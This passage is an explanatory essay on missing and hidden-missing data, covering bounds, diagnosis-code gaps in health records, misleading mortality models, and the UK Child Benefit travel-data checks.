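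The same method works for the claimants if the agency knows who has a mobility aid. Suppose that 70% of impaired claimants have one and 10% of the others do, and that only impairment itself affects whether an answer is on file. The agency can then proceed as follows:

1. Among the 120 people who answered "yes", 84 have an aid, which is 70%.
2. Among the 640 who answered "no", 64 have an aid, which is 10%.
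3. Among all 1,000 claimants, including those with blanks, 220 have an aid, which is 22%.
4. If p is the share who are impaired, then 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.22, so p = 0.2.

The agency gets the true figure even though the data are MNAR. The method works only if the graph has no arrow from the mobility aid to R. If people with aids also have helpers who fill in their forms, that arrow belongs in the graph and the answer will be wrong.

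Mohan and Pearl show that data can sometimes refute MAR. This does not contradict the equal-fit theorem, because they use a stricter version of MAR, in which missingness may depend only on columns with no gaps. That version can be tested only if at least two columns have gaps, so it cannot be tested here, where only one column is incomplete. Even when a test is possible, it can refute MAR but never confirm it.

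### Bounds in place of a single guess

An agency that has no credible account of its blanks can still report what the answers imply without one. At least 120 claimants are impaired, and at most 120 + 240 are, so the share is between 12% and 36%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the general formula. For a yes-or-no question, let m be the share of people with a missing answer and a the share of "yes" among those who answered. The true share is then somewhere in the interval

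$$[\,a(1-m),\;\; a(1-m)+m\,]$$

Its width is m, which is 24 percentage points for the claimants. Collecting more data with the same rate of blanks does not narrow it.

Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data narrow the answer to a range without fixing it. Dominitz and Manski defend it by arguing that stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions. They regard MAR as a convention that researchers adopt whether or not they have reason to believe it, and they found that published machine-learning work mostly fills gaps on the same assumption. Rubin and other statisticians have replied that MAR becomes more plausible as an analyst records more about each person, as recording the route does in the claimant example. But Manski argues that there is no general reason to expect this, and that adding a column can even mean that data which were missing at random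 no longer are.

Critics usually object that bounds are too wide to be useful, and sometimes they are. Dominitz and Manski describe a US election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%.

An agency with a 24% gap is in a better position, but whether the bounds are enough depends on the decision. If a rule funds a new service whenever more than 10% of claimants are impaired, the lower bound of 12% is enough to fund it. If the threshold is 25%, it lies between the bounds, so the agency must collect more answers or defend an assumption about the missing ones.

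The agency can make a weaker assumption than MAR. If it assumes that impairment is at least as common among people with blanks as among people who answered, and at most 20 percentage points more common, its range shrinks to 15.8% to 20.6%. With a limit of 10 points, the range would be 15.8% to 18.2%, which excludes the true value. The agency therefore needs a reason for its limit, perhaps from following up a sample of the people with blanks.

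### When the blanks disappear

Now suppose the agency's software stores every blank as "no". The table then shows 120 "yes" and 880 "no" answers, with no gaps or odd codes. It is identical to the table of an agency that asked all 1,000 people and found 120 impaired. This is *hidden missingness*, in which a value that nobody collected appears in the data as an ordinary "no" or zero.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) make the same point with a small example in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. A feature appears in 25% of records if half of the population has it and half of those cases go unrecorded, or if a quarter of the population has it and every case is recorded, so no analysis of that column alone can distinguish the two situations.

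Rubin's three classes all describe the probability of R, so they assume that the analyst knows R for every value. An analyst who receives the claimants' table with the blanks erased will set R to 1 throughout. Seaman and colleagues note that, under Rubin's original definition, data with no missing values are always missing at random. This table therefore meets the condition that is supposed to make inference safe, and the analyst will report 12%.

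Erasing the blanks also makes it harder for the agency to find the 80 overlooked people. It would have to contact 880 claimants, of whom one in eleven is impaired, instead of 240, of whom one in three is.

The bounds also widen. An analyst who learns that some of the "no" entries are really blanks, but not how many, can say only that the share is between 12% and 100%. If the agency had kept only a count of the blanks, the upper bound would return to 36%, even if nobody could tell which claimants' entries were blank.

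Hidden missingness of this kind can be very large. Zhou and colleagues worked with a US healthcare provider whose records included 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 and marked 40.5% of them as vaccinated. According to official data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region were vaccinated. The gap probably arose because many people were vaccinated at pharmacies or mass vaccination sites that did not report to the hospital system. If the tested adults resembled the region's adults, the records captured only about 45% to 54% of those who were vaccinated.

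The problem is now *misclassification*, meaning that a recorded value may be wrong. In the terms of the previous section, the claimants' table has a specificity of 100%, because nobody gets a "yes" by mistake, and a sensitivity of 60%. An agency that knew the sensitivity could divide the recorded share by it and get 0.12 / 0.6 = 20%. But it would have to get the 60% from another source, because the table is equally compatible with a sensitivity of 100% or 12%.

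Machine-learning researchers study the same situation as *learning from positive and unlabelled data*. They trust each recorded "yes" and treat everything else as unknown. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases a patient has but not the ones they lack. They show that an analyst who knows either the true share of positives or the fraction of positives that are labelled can calculate the other, but needs an extra assumption to get either one in the first place.

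Analysts often assume that some recognisable group consists entirely of positives. Suppose the agency knows from another source that 50 of its claimants are blind, and 30 of them have a "yes" on file. If other impaired claimants are just as likely to have one, the sensitivity is 60%. Without such an assumption, an analyst may count every unlabelled case as negative. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which develops a correction for underreporting, includes this method as a baseline and states that the method assumes no underreporting.

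Treating the "no" entries as unknown restores R, which is now 1 for a recorded "yes" and 0 for everyone else. Every person who is not impaired has a missing value, so missingness depends on the hidden value and the data are MNAR. The agency also loses 640 correct answers because it can no longer distinguish them from the 240 blanks.

Data with the blanks erased still have some uses. Bekker and Davis explain that if every positive case has the same chance of being labelled, a model that treats unlabelled cases as negative will still rank people correctly, although its probabilities will be too low. The claimants' data don't meet that condition, because the agency has a "yes" for all the impaired online applicants but only half of the impaired paper applicants. With the blanks erased, paper applicants appear about twice as likely as online applicants to be impaired (16.7% against 7.7%), when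 they are actually more than four times as likely (33.3% against 7.7%). If the clerks had kept fewer than 23% of the paper answers, online applicants would have appeared more likely to be impaired.

### When there is no column

If the form never asked about impairment, R is 0 for everyone. The bounds widen to 0% and 100%, and the analyst has no answers from which to fill in the missing ones. In their missingness graphs, Mohan and Pearl give an R to each variable with some missing values and classify a variable that nobody observed as *latent*. An analyst has to think of a latent variable before adding it to the graph.

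Impairment is then an *omitted variable*, and it can distort conclusions about the columns that do exist. One of the examples in Zhou and colleagues has two features, X₁ and X₂, that affect an outcome Y. With convenient numbers filled in, it reads

$$X_2=-3X_1+\nu_2,\qquad Y=3X_1+X_2+\nu_Y$$

where X₁ and the two noise terms ν₂ and ν_Y are independent and have a variance of 1. An analyst with both columns finds that Y rises by 1 when X₂ rises by 1 and X₁ stays fixed. Without the column for X₁, the best coefficient for X₂ is only 0.1, because a high X₂ usually comes with a low X₁, which pulls Y down. The column for X₂ is complete and accurate, but its coefficient no longer measures the effect of X₂ alone.

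It is worse if a field disappears after someone has fitted a model. Suppose a new version of the form drops X₁ and the software fills it with 0. The old model will predict Y from X₂ alone, with a coefficient of 1. Its average squared error will be 10, compared with 2 for guessing the average of Y every time.

### Prediction can sometimes do without the class

Missing data can be less of a problem for prediction than for estimating how common something is or how one thing affects another. Suppose the agency wants to predict which claimants will need home care next year, and it knows who needed it in past years. It can treat "blank" as a third answer and learn how often people with a blank went on to need care. This works even if the data are MNAR, because the agency doesn't have to know the missing answers.

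A blank may even be more informative than the value would have been. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of doctors who don't measure cholesterol in patients who seem healthy, so that a missing measurement suggests a good prognosis. Groenwold simulated 20,000 people whose risk of an outcome depended on one measurable quantity and one hidden one. The measurement was missing for about half of them, mostly people at low risk. A model with complete measurements had a c-statistic of 0.663, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a person who has the outcome than to one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model with the incomplete measurements and an extra column marking the gaps scored 0.699, because the gaps carried information about the hidden quantity.

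This advantage lasted only as long as the reasons for the missing measurements stayed the same. When Groenwold applied the second model to new people whose measurements were missing purely by chance, its score fell to 0.541. When every new person had a measurement, the score was 0.663, but the model overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average. The model itself could cause such a change, because doctors who learn that it uses cholesterol may start measuring cholesterol in more patients. A missing measurement will then no longer mean what it meant in the training data.

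Zhou and colleagues prove that if the data include R, the best predictor stays the same when the rates of missing values change. This result seems more optimistic, but it assumes that values go missing either completely at random or for reasons that depend only on fully observed columns. In Groenwold's simulation, missingness depended on the measurement itself and on the hidden quantity, so the guarantee did not apply. The class of missingness therefore matters for prediction too when the process that produces the blanks can change.

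If the blanks are stored as "no", even purely random losses can lead to errors. Suppose a second agency has the same kind of claimants but keeps every answer. Nobody marked "no" in its records is impaired, but one in eleven people marked "no" in the original agency's erased table is. A model fitted to one agency's records will therefore make errors when applied to the other's.

Zhou and colleagues found a partial remedy for random losses. If two agencies have the same true share of impaired claimants, but the first records 12% and the second 18%, the second must be recording impaired claimants 1.5 times as often. That ratio is enough to adapt a predictor from one agency to the other, though the true share remains unknown. The method worked well in simulations that met its assumptions. But on real records from two hospitals, the unadjusted models ranked patients' risk of death better than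 the adjusted ones, whichever hospital the model was adapted from. This was probably because the hospitals' patients also differed and because doctors choose tests according to a patient's condition.

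## What a missing diagnosis code means, and what models learn from it

Diagnoses are especially prone to hidden missingness because the usual way of recording them has no blank field to show that information is missing. A *diagnosis code* is a short label from a standard list, such as the International Classification of Diseases, which US hospitals use for billing. A patient's record contains the code for diabetes only if somebody adds it, so the code is absent both when a doctor has ruled out diabetes and when the doctor has never seen the patient.

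### How an illness fails to become a code

To receive a diagnosis code, a person must first see a doctor. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, cites estimates that up to half of the US population has no contact with health care in a given year. The doctor must then look for the condition, which may have no obvious symptoms at first, as with diabetes.

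A doctor who recognises a condition may still not code it. Ford, Rooney and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, explain that doctors can be wary of giving a patient a stigmatised or distressing diagnosis, such as dementia. They may enter a symptom code instead, or describe the problem in a free-text note, which researchers often can't see. Herrett, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Data Resource Profile*, describe a UK database of general practice records for 11.3 million patients. Its standard version leaves out free text, which often identifies patients. It also lacks many hospital details, because these reach a general practitioner's record only if staff type them in.

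Payment affects coding too. In 2004 the UK began paying general practitioners to record items such as smoking status, and Herrett and colleagues show that many of these records became more complete afterward. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example from hospital billing. Albumin, a fluid for patients with sepsis, costs more than the alternative, so hospitals are more likely to bill for sepsis when they use it. Among patients on the cheaper fluid, only the most severe cases get the code. A researcher who compares coded patients will therefore think albumin works better than it does.

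Doctors' habits also vary between places. AcademyHealth, a US health-research organisation, describes a 2010 study in which Song and colleagues looked at people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for Americans over 65. People who moved to regions with more intensive medical care had more tests and gained more diagnosis codes for chronic illnesses than people who moved to regions with less intensive care. Few people choose a region because they are about to fall ill, so at least part of the difference was probably due to the doctors' habits.

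### Weak and strong answers of "no"

Williams calls a "no" *weak* if it rests on little information and *strong* if it rests on a lot. The amount depends on the patient's *opportunity for information*, meaning the visits, tests and other contacts at which somebody could have recorded the condition. In a study of 79,354 people with type 2 diabetes at one US health organisation, the median patient had 22 such contacts before the study's starting point, but the number ranged from 2 to 1,437. A patient with 2 contacts and a patient with 1,437 both count as not depressed if neither has a code for depression, though even the second may never have been asked about it.

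The number of contacts matters most for conditions that come and go or depend on a doctor's judgement, such as depression and shortness of breath, and less for hypertension, which is permanent, common and easy to measure.

Researchers often try to treat patients equally by counting only the codes from a fixed period, such as the last two years. When Williams applied this rule to the diabetes study, the median number of contacts fell from 22 to 4, and about a third of patients had only two. Williams objects that researchers who use the rule knowingly replace correct information with false information. If a doctor coded a lifelong condition five years ago and nobody has repeated the code since, the study counts the patient as not having it.

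Lifelong conditions can similarly disappear from Medicare's files. Each yearly marker for a chronic condition is based on codes from that year or from a fixed number of years, so a person's diabetes can appear one year and be gone the next. *Insurance-Related Differences in Chronic Conditions Data Warehouse Comorbidities of Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025), which examined heart-bypass patients, avoided this by counting a condition if any yearly file since 1999 listed it before the operation.

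A researcher could instead keep only patients with plenty of data, for whom a missing code is stronger evidence that the condition is absent. But those patients tend to be sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 people who had anaesthesia. Patients in class four of a standard fitness scale had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class one. A researcher who studied only well-documented patients would therefore learn little about healthy ones.

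### How missing codes distort the links between illnesses

Missing codes can make two conditions look less closely related than they are. In an example from Ford and colleagues, 10% of people have condition B. Condition A affects 60% of them and 20% of everyone else, so it is three times as common among people with B. Doctors record 60% of the true cases of A and 85% of the true cases of B, and make a few false entries. In the resulting records, A appears in about 33% of people with a code for B and 16% of people without one, so it seems only twice as common.

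This example assumes that a missed code for A is unrelated to a missed code for B. Williams points out that the bias can go the other way if both codes depend on how often a person sees a doctor. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 20% of people. Half the population sees doctors often and gets a code for 90% of its conditions, while the other half gets a code for 10%. Among people with a code for the first condition, 16.4% also have a code for the second, compared with 9.3% of everyone else. The conditions seem related because some people see doctors more often.

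Ford and colleagues tried to correct the first kind of bias by giving a statistical model prior estimates of how often doctors miss each condition. In simulated data, the correction brought the estimated associations much closer to the true ones. In real UK records, it did not improve the model's ability to identify people with dementia. The team also had trouble finding the error rates the method needs.

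### How much a missing code tells

Large research networks still treat a missing code as "no". *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* (Reps, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested five formulas for stroke risk on nine databases from three countries. The researchers assumed that patients did not have a condition if they had no record of it. They also entered 0 for missing data on smoking and family history, which insurance claims rarely contain, so everyone without an entry was counted as a lifelong non-smoker with no family history of the disease.

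Researchers have a practical reason to treat a missing code as an absence of disease. Herrett and colleagues write that it "must be interpreted" this way, because their database contains no other information about it. The assumption also causes few errors for rare conditions, but a few errors can matter. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automated selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully checked one and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate.

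To measure *coding sensitivity* (s in the earlier formula), researchers have to examine people whether or not they have a code, which is expensive. Most validation studies save money by checking only whether people with a code have the disease, so they can't find the cases that doctors missed.

Ford and colleagues collected 16 studies of anxiety, depression and dementia that did look for missed cases. In one, researchers screened 816 patients at 21 Dutch family practices and diagnosed anxiety with a structured interview. The practices had recorded anxiety for 16.5% of the people who had it, and had no record of it for 97.2% of those who didn't. The table lists four of the results, and its last two columns give the chance, calculated with Bayes' rule, that a person has the condition if 10% of the population does.

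| Condition and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance if nothing is recorded | Chance if it is recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety, Dutch practices | 16.5% | 97.2% | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| Anxiety, Catalan health centres | 32.0% | 90.0% | 7.7% | 26.2% |
| Depression, Dutch practices | 43.0% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 46.0% |
| Depression, 36 studies combined | 36.4% | 83.7% | 7.8% | 19.9% |

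In the first row, an analyst who knew nothing about a patient would put the chance of anxiety at 10%. Finding no sign of anxiety in the record lowers that chance only to 8.7%. If the sensitivity were 95% and the specificity 99%, a missing code would lower it to 0.6%.

Ford and colleagues list the first row's figure under "coded evidence", but the definition they give for that study also counts medication, referrals and free text. If that definition is right, codes alone would have found at most 16.5% of cases. The Catalan study counted only codes, so its 32% is the better measure of coding. A structured interview may also pick up mild cases that a doctor saw no reason to label, which would make the records look less useful for deciding who needs treatment than they are.

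*A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, 2021) concludes that billing codes generally have low sensitivity and high specificity, so the presence of a code is better evidence of disease than the absence of a code is of health. The table supports this, although at a prevalence of 10%, even a recorded diagnosis of anxiety or depression is more likely to be wrong than right.

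Free text can recover some of the missing cases. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein describe a study of allergic reactions to drugs in which only 39% of patients without a code were actually free of reactions. When the researchers also used software to read doctors' notes, 76% of negative results were correct. Since most patients without a code had in fact had a reaction, the sample must have contained an unusually large number of people with reactions, and neither figure would apply to ordinary patients.

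Some groups of patients have much better records than others. *Insurance-Related Differences* compares two kinds of Medicare coverage among 1,158,701 people who had bypass surgery. Doctors send claims for traditional Medicare patients to the government, but claims for Medicare Advantage patients go to a private insurer and don't reach the file that the government uses to mark chronic conditions. For traditional Medicare patients, the rates of diabetes, hypertension and lung disease in that file are close to those in a registry kept by heart surgeons. This suggests that the file captures these patients' conditions well, although the file and the registry could have similar totals and still disagree about individual patients.

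The same file showed chronic kidney disease in 32.3% of patients with traditional Medicare but only 10.5% of those with Medicare Advantage. If the true rate was 32.3% in both groups and the file had no false entries, about 24% of the Medicare Advantage patients without a code had the disease. The real figure may be somewhat lower, since fewer of these patients were on dialysis, according to a separate file that covers the two groups more evenly. Still, a missing code meant something quite different in each group, even though all the patients in the study had the same operation.

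### When an illness seems to protect

If the chance that a code is missing depends on how ill the patient is, an illness can appear to prevent death. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have diabetes. Of the patients with diabetes, 15% die, compared with 10% of the others. Staff code diabetes for 80% of the diabetic patients who survive but only 40% of those who die, because the records of the dying are full of more urgent problems.

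| Group | Died | Survived | Death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has diabetes | 60 | 340 | 15.0% |
| Does not have diabetes | 60 | 540 | 10.0% |
| Has a diabetes code | 24 | 272 | 8.1% |
| Has no diabetes code | 96 | 608 | 13.6% |

Researchers usually report such comparisons as an *odds ratio*, the odds of death in one group divided by the odds in the other. Here the true odds ratio for diabetes is 1.59, which means diabetes is harmful. The odds ratio calculated from the codes is 0.56, which makes diabetes look protective.

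Researchers first found this pattern in hospital data decades ago. Vaughan-Sarrazin, Lu and Cram (2011), in *The impact of paradoxical comorbidities on risk-adjusted mortality of Medicare beneficiaries*, summarise two early studies. In 1988 Jencks, Williams and Kay found in hospital discharge data that patients with a secondary diagnosis of diabetes, hypertension, angina or several other conditions were significantly less likely to die within 30 days than patients without one. In 1992 Iezzoni and colleagues analysed patients admitted for stroke, pneumonia, heart attack and heart failure as separate groups. Many chronic conditions again seemed protective, with odds ratios from 0.37 to 0.70.

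Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues then examined about 2.7 million heart attack admissions and 2.0 million bypass operations among Medicare patients from 1994 to 2005. Ten conditions, including hypertension, obesity and depression, were linked to a lower risk of death after a heart attack. The odds ratio for death with at least one of these conditions fell from 0.69 in 1994–95 to 0.54 in 2004–05. For bypass patients, using a slightly longer list of conditions, it fell from 0.57 to 0.31.

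Jencks and Iezzoni and their colleagues suspected that hospitals were less likely to code chronic conditions for the sickest patients. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues treat this as one of three possible explanations. The second is that the apparent protection is partly real, since patients with hypertension do not have low blood pressure, which can be a sign of a failing heart. The third is that surgeons select their patients and can decline to operate on frail ones, which would explain why the apparent protection was stronger for bypass surgery than for heart attacks. Dementia fits this third explanation well, because it was linked to more deaths after a heart attack but fewer after bypass surgery, which patients with severe dementia probably seldom get.

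The share of heart-attack patients with a code for hypertension rose from 39.8% to 58.9% during this period, a much faster increase than in the general population, which is good evidence that coding changed. But it does not show that hospitals left out codes for dying patients in particular. To test that, researchers would have to compare the codes with the patients' full charts.

These conditions can also distort comparisons between hospitals. A model that has learned that hypertension is protective will expect fewer deaths at a hospital that codes it diligently, so the hospital will look worse for the same number of deaths. Trends over time are affected too. The odds of death after a heart attack fell by 21% over the period when Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues adjusted for the seemingly protective conditions, and by 29% when they left them out. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way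 round, but its results are clear.)

*Insurance-Related Differences* shows a more recent version of the problem. After adjustment for age, sex, neighbourhood and similar factors, patients with Medicare Advantage had a median survival only 15 days shorter than those with traditional Medicare. When the researchers also adjusted for chronic conditions, the gap grew to 507 days. This adjustment matched patients with few diagnosis codes across the two programs. Those in traditional Medicare really were healthier, but many in Medicare Advantage had illnesses missing from the file. An analyst who didn't know where the codes came from could conclude that private insurance had shortened people's lives by more than a year.

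### Asthma and pneumonia

An illness can also look protective when its code is correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit high-risk patients to hospital. One model produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

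Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. But the models had no field for this treatment. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, people with asthma would have lost the care that had made their risk low.

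The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too dangerous to use on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect it to find out what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on the same kind of data. That model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but an expert could see the asthma term and remove or change it.

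Adding a column for intensive care would not be enough. The hospital needs to know how likely a patient is to die *if sent home*, and it has to decide before any treatment begins. If nearly every past patient with asthma received intensive care, the data contain few examples of what happens without it. The researchers would need outside evidence, such as the medical knowledge that led doctors to admit these patients.

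### What the timing of a test reveals

A laboratory test also carries information about the doctor who ordered it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 eligible patients who attended two Boston hospitals in one year and checked whether the hospitals' records listed them as alive three years after that year ended. After allowing for age, sex and race, they found that having a test, regardless of the result, was linked to survival for 233 of 272 types of test. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these types and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

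Agniel and colleagues then looked only at patients who had a test and compared how well its result and its timing predicted survival. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and, for repeated tests, the interval since the last one. Of the 210 types of test compared, 174 improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of those 174, timing predicted survival better than the result did.

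Among patients whose white blood cell count was tested at 4 a.m. and was normal, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the difference.

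Test results still matter, since the best predictions for 127 of the 210 types of test used both the result and the timing. Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models with one type of test at a time, so their study provides little evidence of how much timing would add to a model that already has a patient's full history.

### What a model does with a blank

Most models need a number in every cell, so somebody has to decide what to do with patients who did not have a test. Take lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of patients in shock. The main options are:

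- *Zero filling.* The software enters 0. No living patient has a lactate level of 0, but a simple model will treat it as a very healthy result.
- *Imputation.* The software estimates the value from the patient's other data. The usual methods assume that the value is missing at random, and the model then treats the estimate like a measurement.
- *An indicator column.* The software fills the cell with any fixed number and adds a second column that marks the value as missing. The model can then learn how patients without the test usually fare.
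- *A default branch.* A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above 2. Some programs for building trees, such as XGBoost, try sending all the blanks down each branch during training and keep the direction that gives better predictions.

If most patients without a lactate test were well enough not to need one, the decision tree will learn to send blanks down the same branch as normal results. A patient in shock whose blood sample gets lost will go down that branch too.

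Imputation does not necessarily hide which tests doctors ordered. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, researchers used one neural network to fill the gaps in 39 laboratory measurements, then a second to make the predictions. They note that the second network could still partly detect the pattern of missing tests.

Indicator columns and default branches don't help with diagnosis codes. A column for diabetes codes contains 1 if the patient has the code and 0 otherwise. An extra column marking everyone without a code would be the same column with the digits swapped, so the model would learn nothing new from it. A tree would never use its default branch, because the cell contains a 0 instead of being empty. A count of each patient's earlier contacts would be more useful, since it could help a model distinguish zeros that are weak evidence that the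 patient doesn't have diabetes from zeros that are strong evidence.

### When missing tests help a model, and when they mislead it

Many researchers regard gaps in laboratory data as useful information. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, tested this on patients at a Boston hospital, including 32,618 on their first day in intensive care. They created indicators of whether each patient was missing a result for each of 36 laboratory tests, ranging from tests almost every patient had to tests most patients lacked. A model given only these indicators, without the test results, predicted death within 30 days of leaving intensive care with a c-statistic of about 0.68. Adding the indicators to the results raised the c-statistic by up to 0.043. Adding them to a standard illness-severity score also improved its predictions.

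A hospital that wants to predict deaths among its own patients has good reason to use this information. But Sharafoddini and colleagues trained and tested their models on patients from the same hospital, so the same test-ordering habits shaped both sets of data. The results don't show whether the models would work at a hospital where doctors order tests differently.

Groenwold's simulation, in which a model lost its advantage once values went missing by chance, also compared several ways of handling missing values. The table gives each method's c-statistic in new patients.

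| Method | Same recording habits | Everyone measured | Half missing by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill with zero, add an indicator | 0.699 | 0.663 | 0.541 |
| Fill with the average, add an indicator | 0.699 | 0.663 | 0.541 |
| Drop patients with blanks | 0.618 | 0.663 | 0.662 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

Filling the blanks with zero or with the average made no difference, because the indicator corrected for whichever number was used. Both methods gave every patient with a blank the same predicted risk of about 20%, the average risk for such patients in the training data. When half the measurements went missing by chance, the patients with blanks were no longer mostly low-risk, but the model still predicted a risk of about 20% for them.

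The last two rows make the alternatives look better than they are. Dropping patients with blanks leaves those patients without a prediction. Multiple imputation fills each gap with a plausible value, and Groenwold's version based that value partly on whether the patient went on to have the outcome, because the simulation had only one measured quantity and nothing else to base it on. A doctor making a prediction does not yet know the outcome, so this method could not achieve the same score in practice.

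Groenwold advises developers to consider how doctors will use the model when choosing a method. If hospital software flags high-risk patients without showing which measurements it used, doctors may keep ordering tests as before. If they work out the score by hand from a printed chart, they will see which measurements it uses, and their habits may change. In the simulation, when a clinic didn't measure the quantity at all, the model with zero filling gave every patient the same risk, which was about 15 percentage points too low on average.

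## Events that were never recorded: the UK Child Benefit checks

Diagnosis codes are often missing because doctors decide what to look for and what to write down. Travel records can be incomplete for a different reason. Airlines must report their passengers on international flights to and from the UK, so a flight home should leave a record, but people who return another way may not leave one.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK and must tell HMRC if they move abroad. Some don't, and HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC tried to find these people with travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated this in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud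 and error* (2026).

### From a missing flight to a stopped payment

In 2025 the checks worked as follows:

1. HMRC gave the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers.
2. The Home Office looked for them in the passenger details that airlines send before a flight. It returned a list of people who seemed to have been out of the UK for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed a few groups, such as people who had died and government employees posted abroad.
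4. It opened an enquiry into each remaining claimant, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to ask for proof of UK residence.
5. Staff assessed the replies. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the claim.

The second step treated a flight out with no recorded flight back as a long absence. This is justified only if the data meet the coverage condition, here by covering every way of coming home. The data covered flights to and from UK airports. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving were not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data.

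The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes the case of a Belfast mother whom the news site calls Maria. She flew from Belfast to Italy in May 2025 and came home through Dublin, which has cheaper and more frequent flights and is less than two hours from Belfast by bus. Her return flight landed outside the UK and nobody checks passports at the land border, so the UK did not record her return. HMRC stopped her payments and wrote that "we have no record of your return".

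People who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had the same problem. Records of flights home could also be missing. Simon Pilbrow told The Detail that he flew both ways through Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna, but HMRC had no record of his return.

HMRC knew that the data had gaps. The Home Office had advised that the data alone could not establish residence. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director general, told MPs that officials had been clear about this "all the way through".

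### What the pilot found

HMRC piloted the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that a claimant still had a job in the UK. If they found any, HMRC did not open an enquiry. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the 4,262 matches from the Home Office. Other checks removed 79, and HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656.

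The table compares the pilot with the 2025 rollout, using the National Audit Office's figures from April 2026. It leaves out matches that HMRC removed for reasons other than payroll records.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
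| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office gives two success rates for the pilot, both based on the same 2,245 ineligible people. They make up 61% of the 3,656 enquiries, which is how often HMRC was right to suspend a payment, and 54% of the 4,183 travel data matches, which is how often a match correctly identified someone as ineligible. The second rate is lower because the matches include 527 people with UK jobs, who count as false alarms.

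Even at 54%, the travel data were informative. The 2,245 people were only 1.1% of the sample, although the true share of ineligible claimants was higher because the method could not find people who had left by ferry. Assuming the method did not miss the great majority of cases, a missing return therefore raised the chance that a claimant was ineligible from a few per cent at most to more than half. That is a good reason to write to a claimant, but a much weaker reason to stop their payments first, as HMRC also did in the pilot. Of the people whose payments it suspended, 39% were eligible.

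HMRC considered the pilot a success, because only 50% of its other Child Benefit enquiries found an ineligible claim.

### What changed before the rollout

HMRC began the full rollout in August 2025 with three changes. It moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, so staff suspended payments without first checking whether the claimant had a UK job. It sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. The Home Office also searched for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months.

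*Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, described the payroll check as "inadvertently omitted". But the National Audit Office found that staff had decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move it. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and managers thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements.

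HMRC did not intend the longer look-back, and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, partly because about the same share of records matched as in the pilot.

### Why a longer look-back can cause more false flags

Consider an invented family that lives in the UK and takes three trips abroad a year, four months apart. Suppose that each return has a 2% chance of going unrecorded. When that happens, the family appears to be abroad until its next recorded journey about four months later, well past the 12-week limit. The chance of at least one false absence in n trips is

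$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

Extending the look-back from 12 months to five years raises n from 3 to 15. The chance that such a family would get a false flag rises from 5.9% to 26.1%, even though the data are no less accurate.

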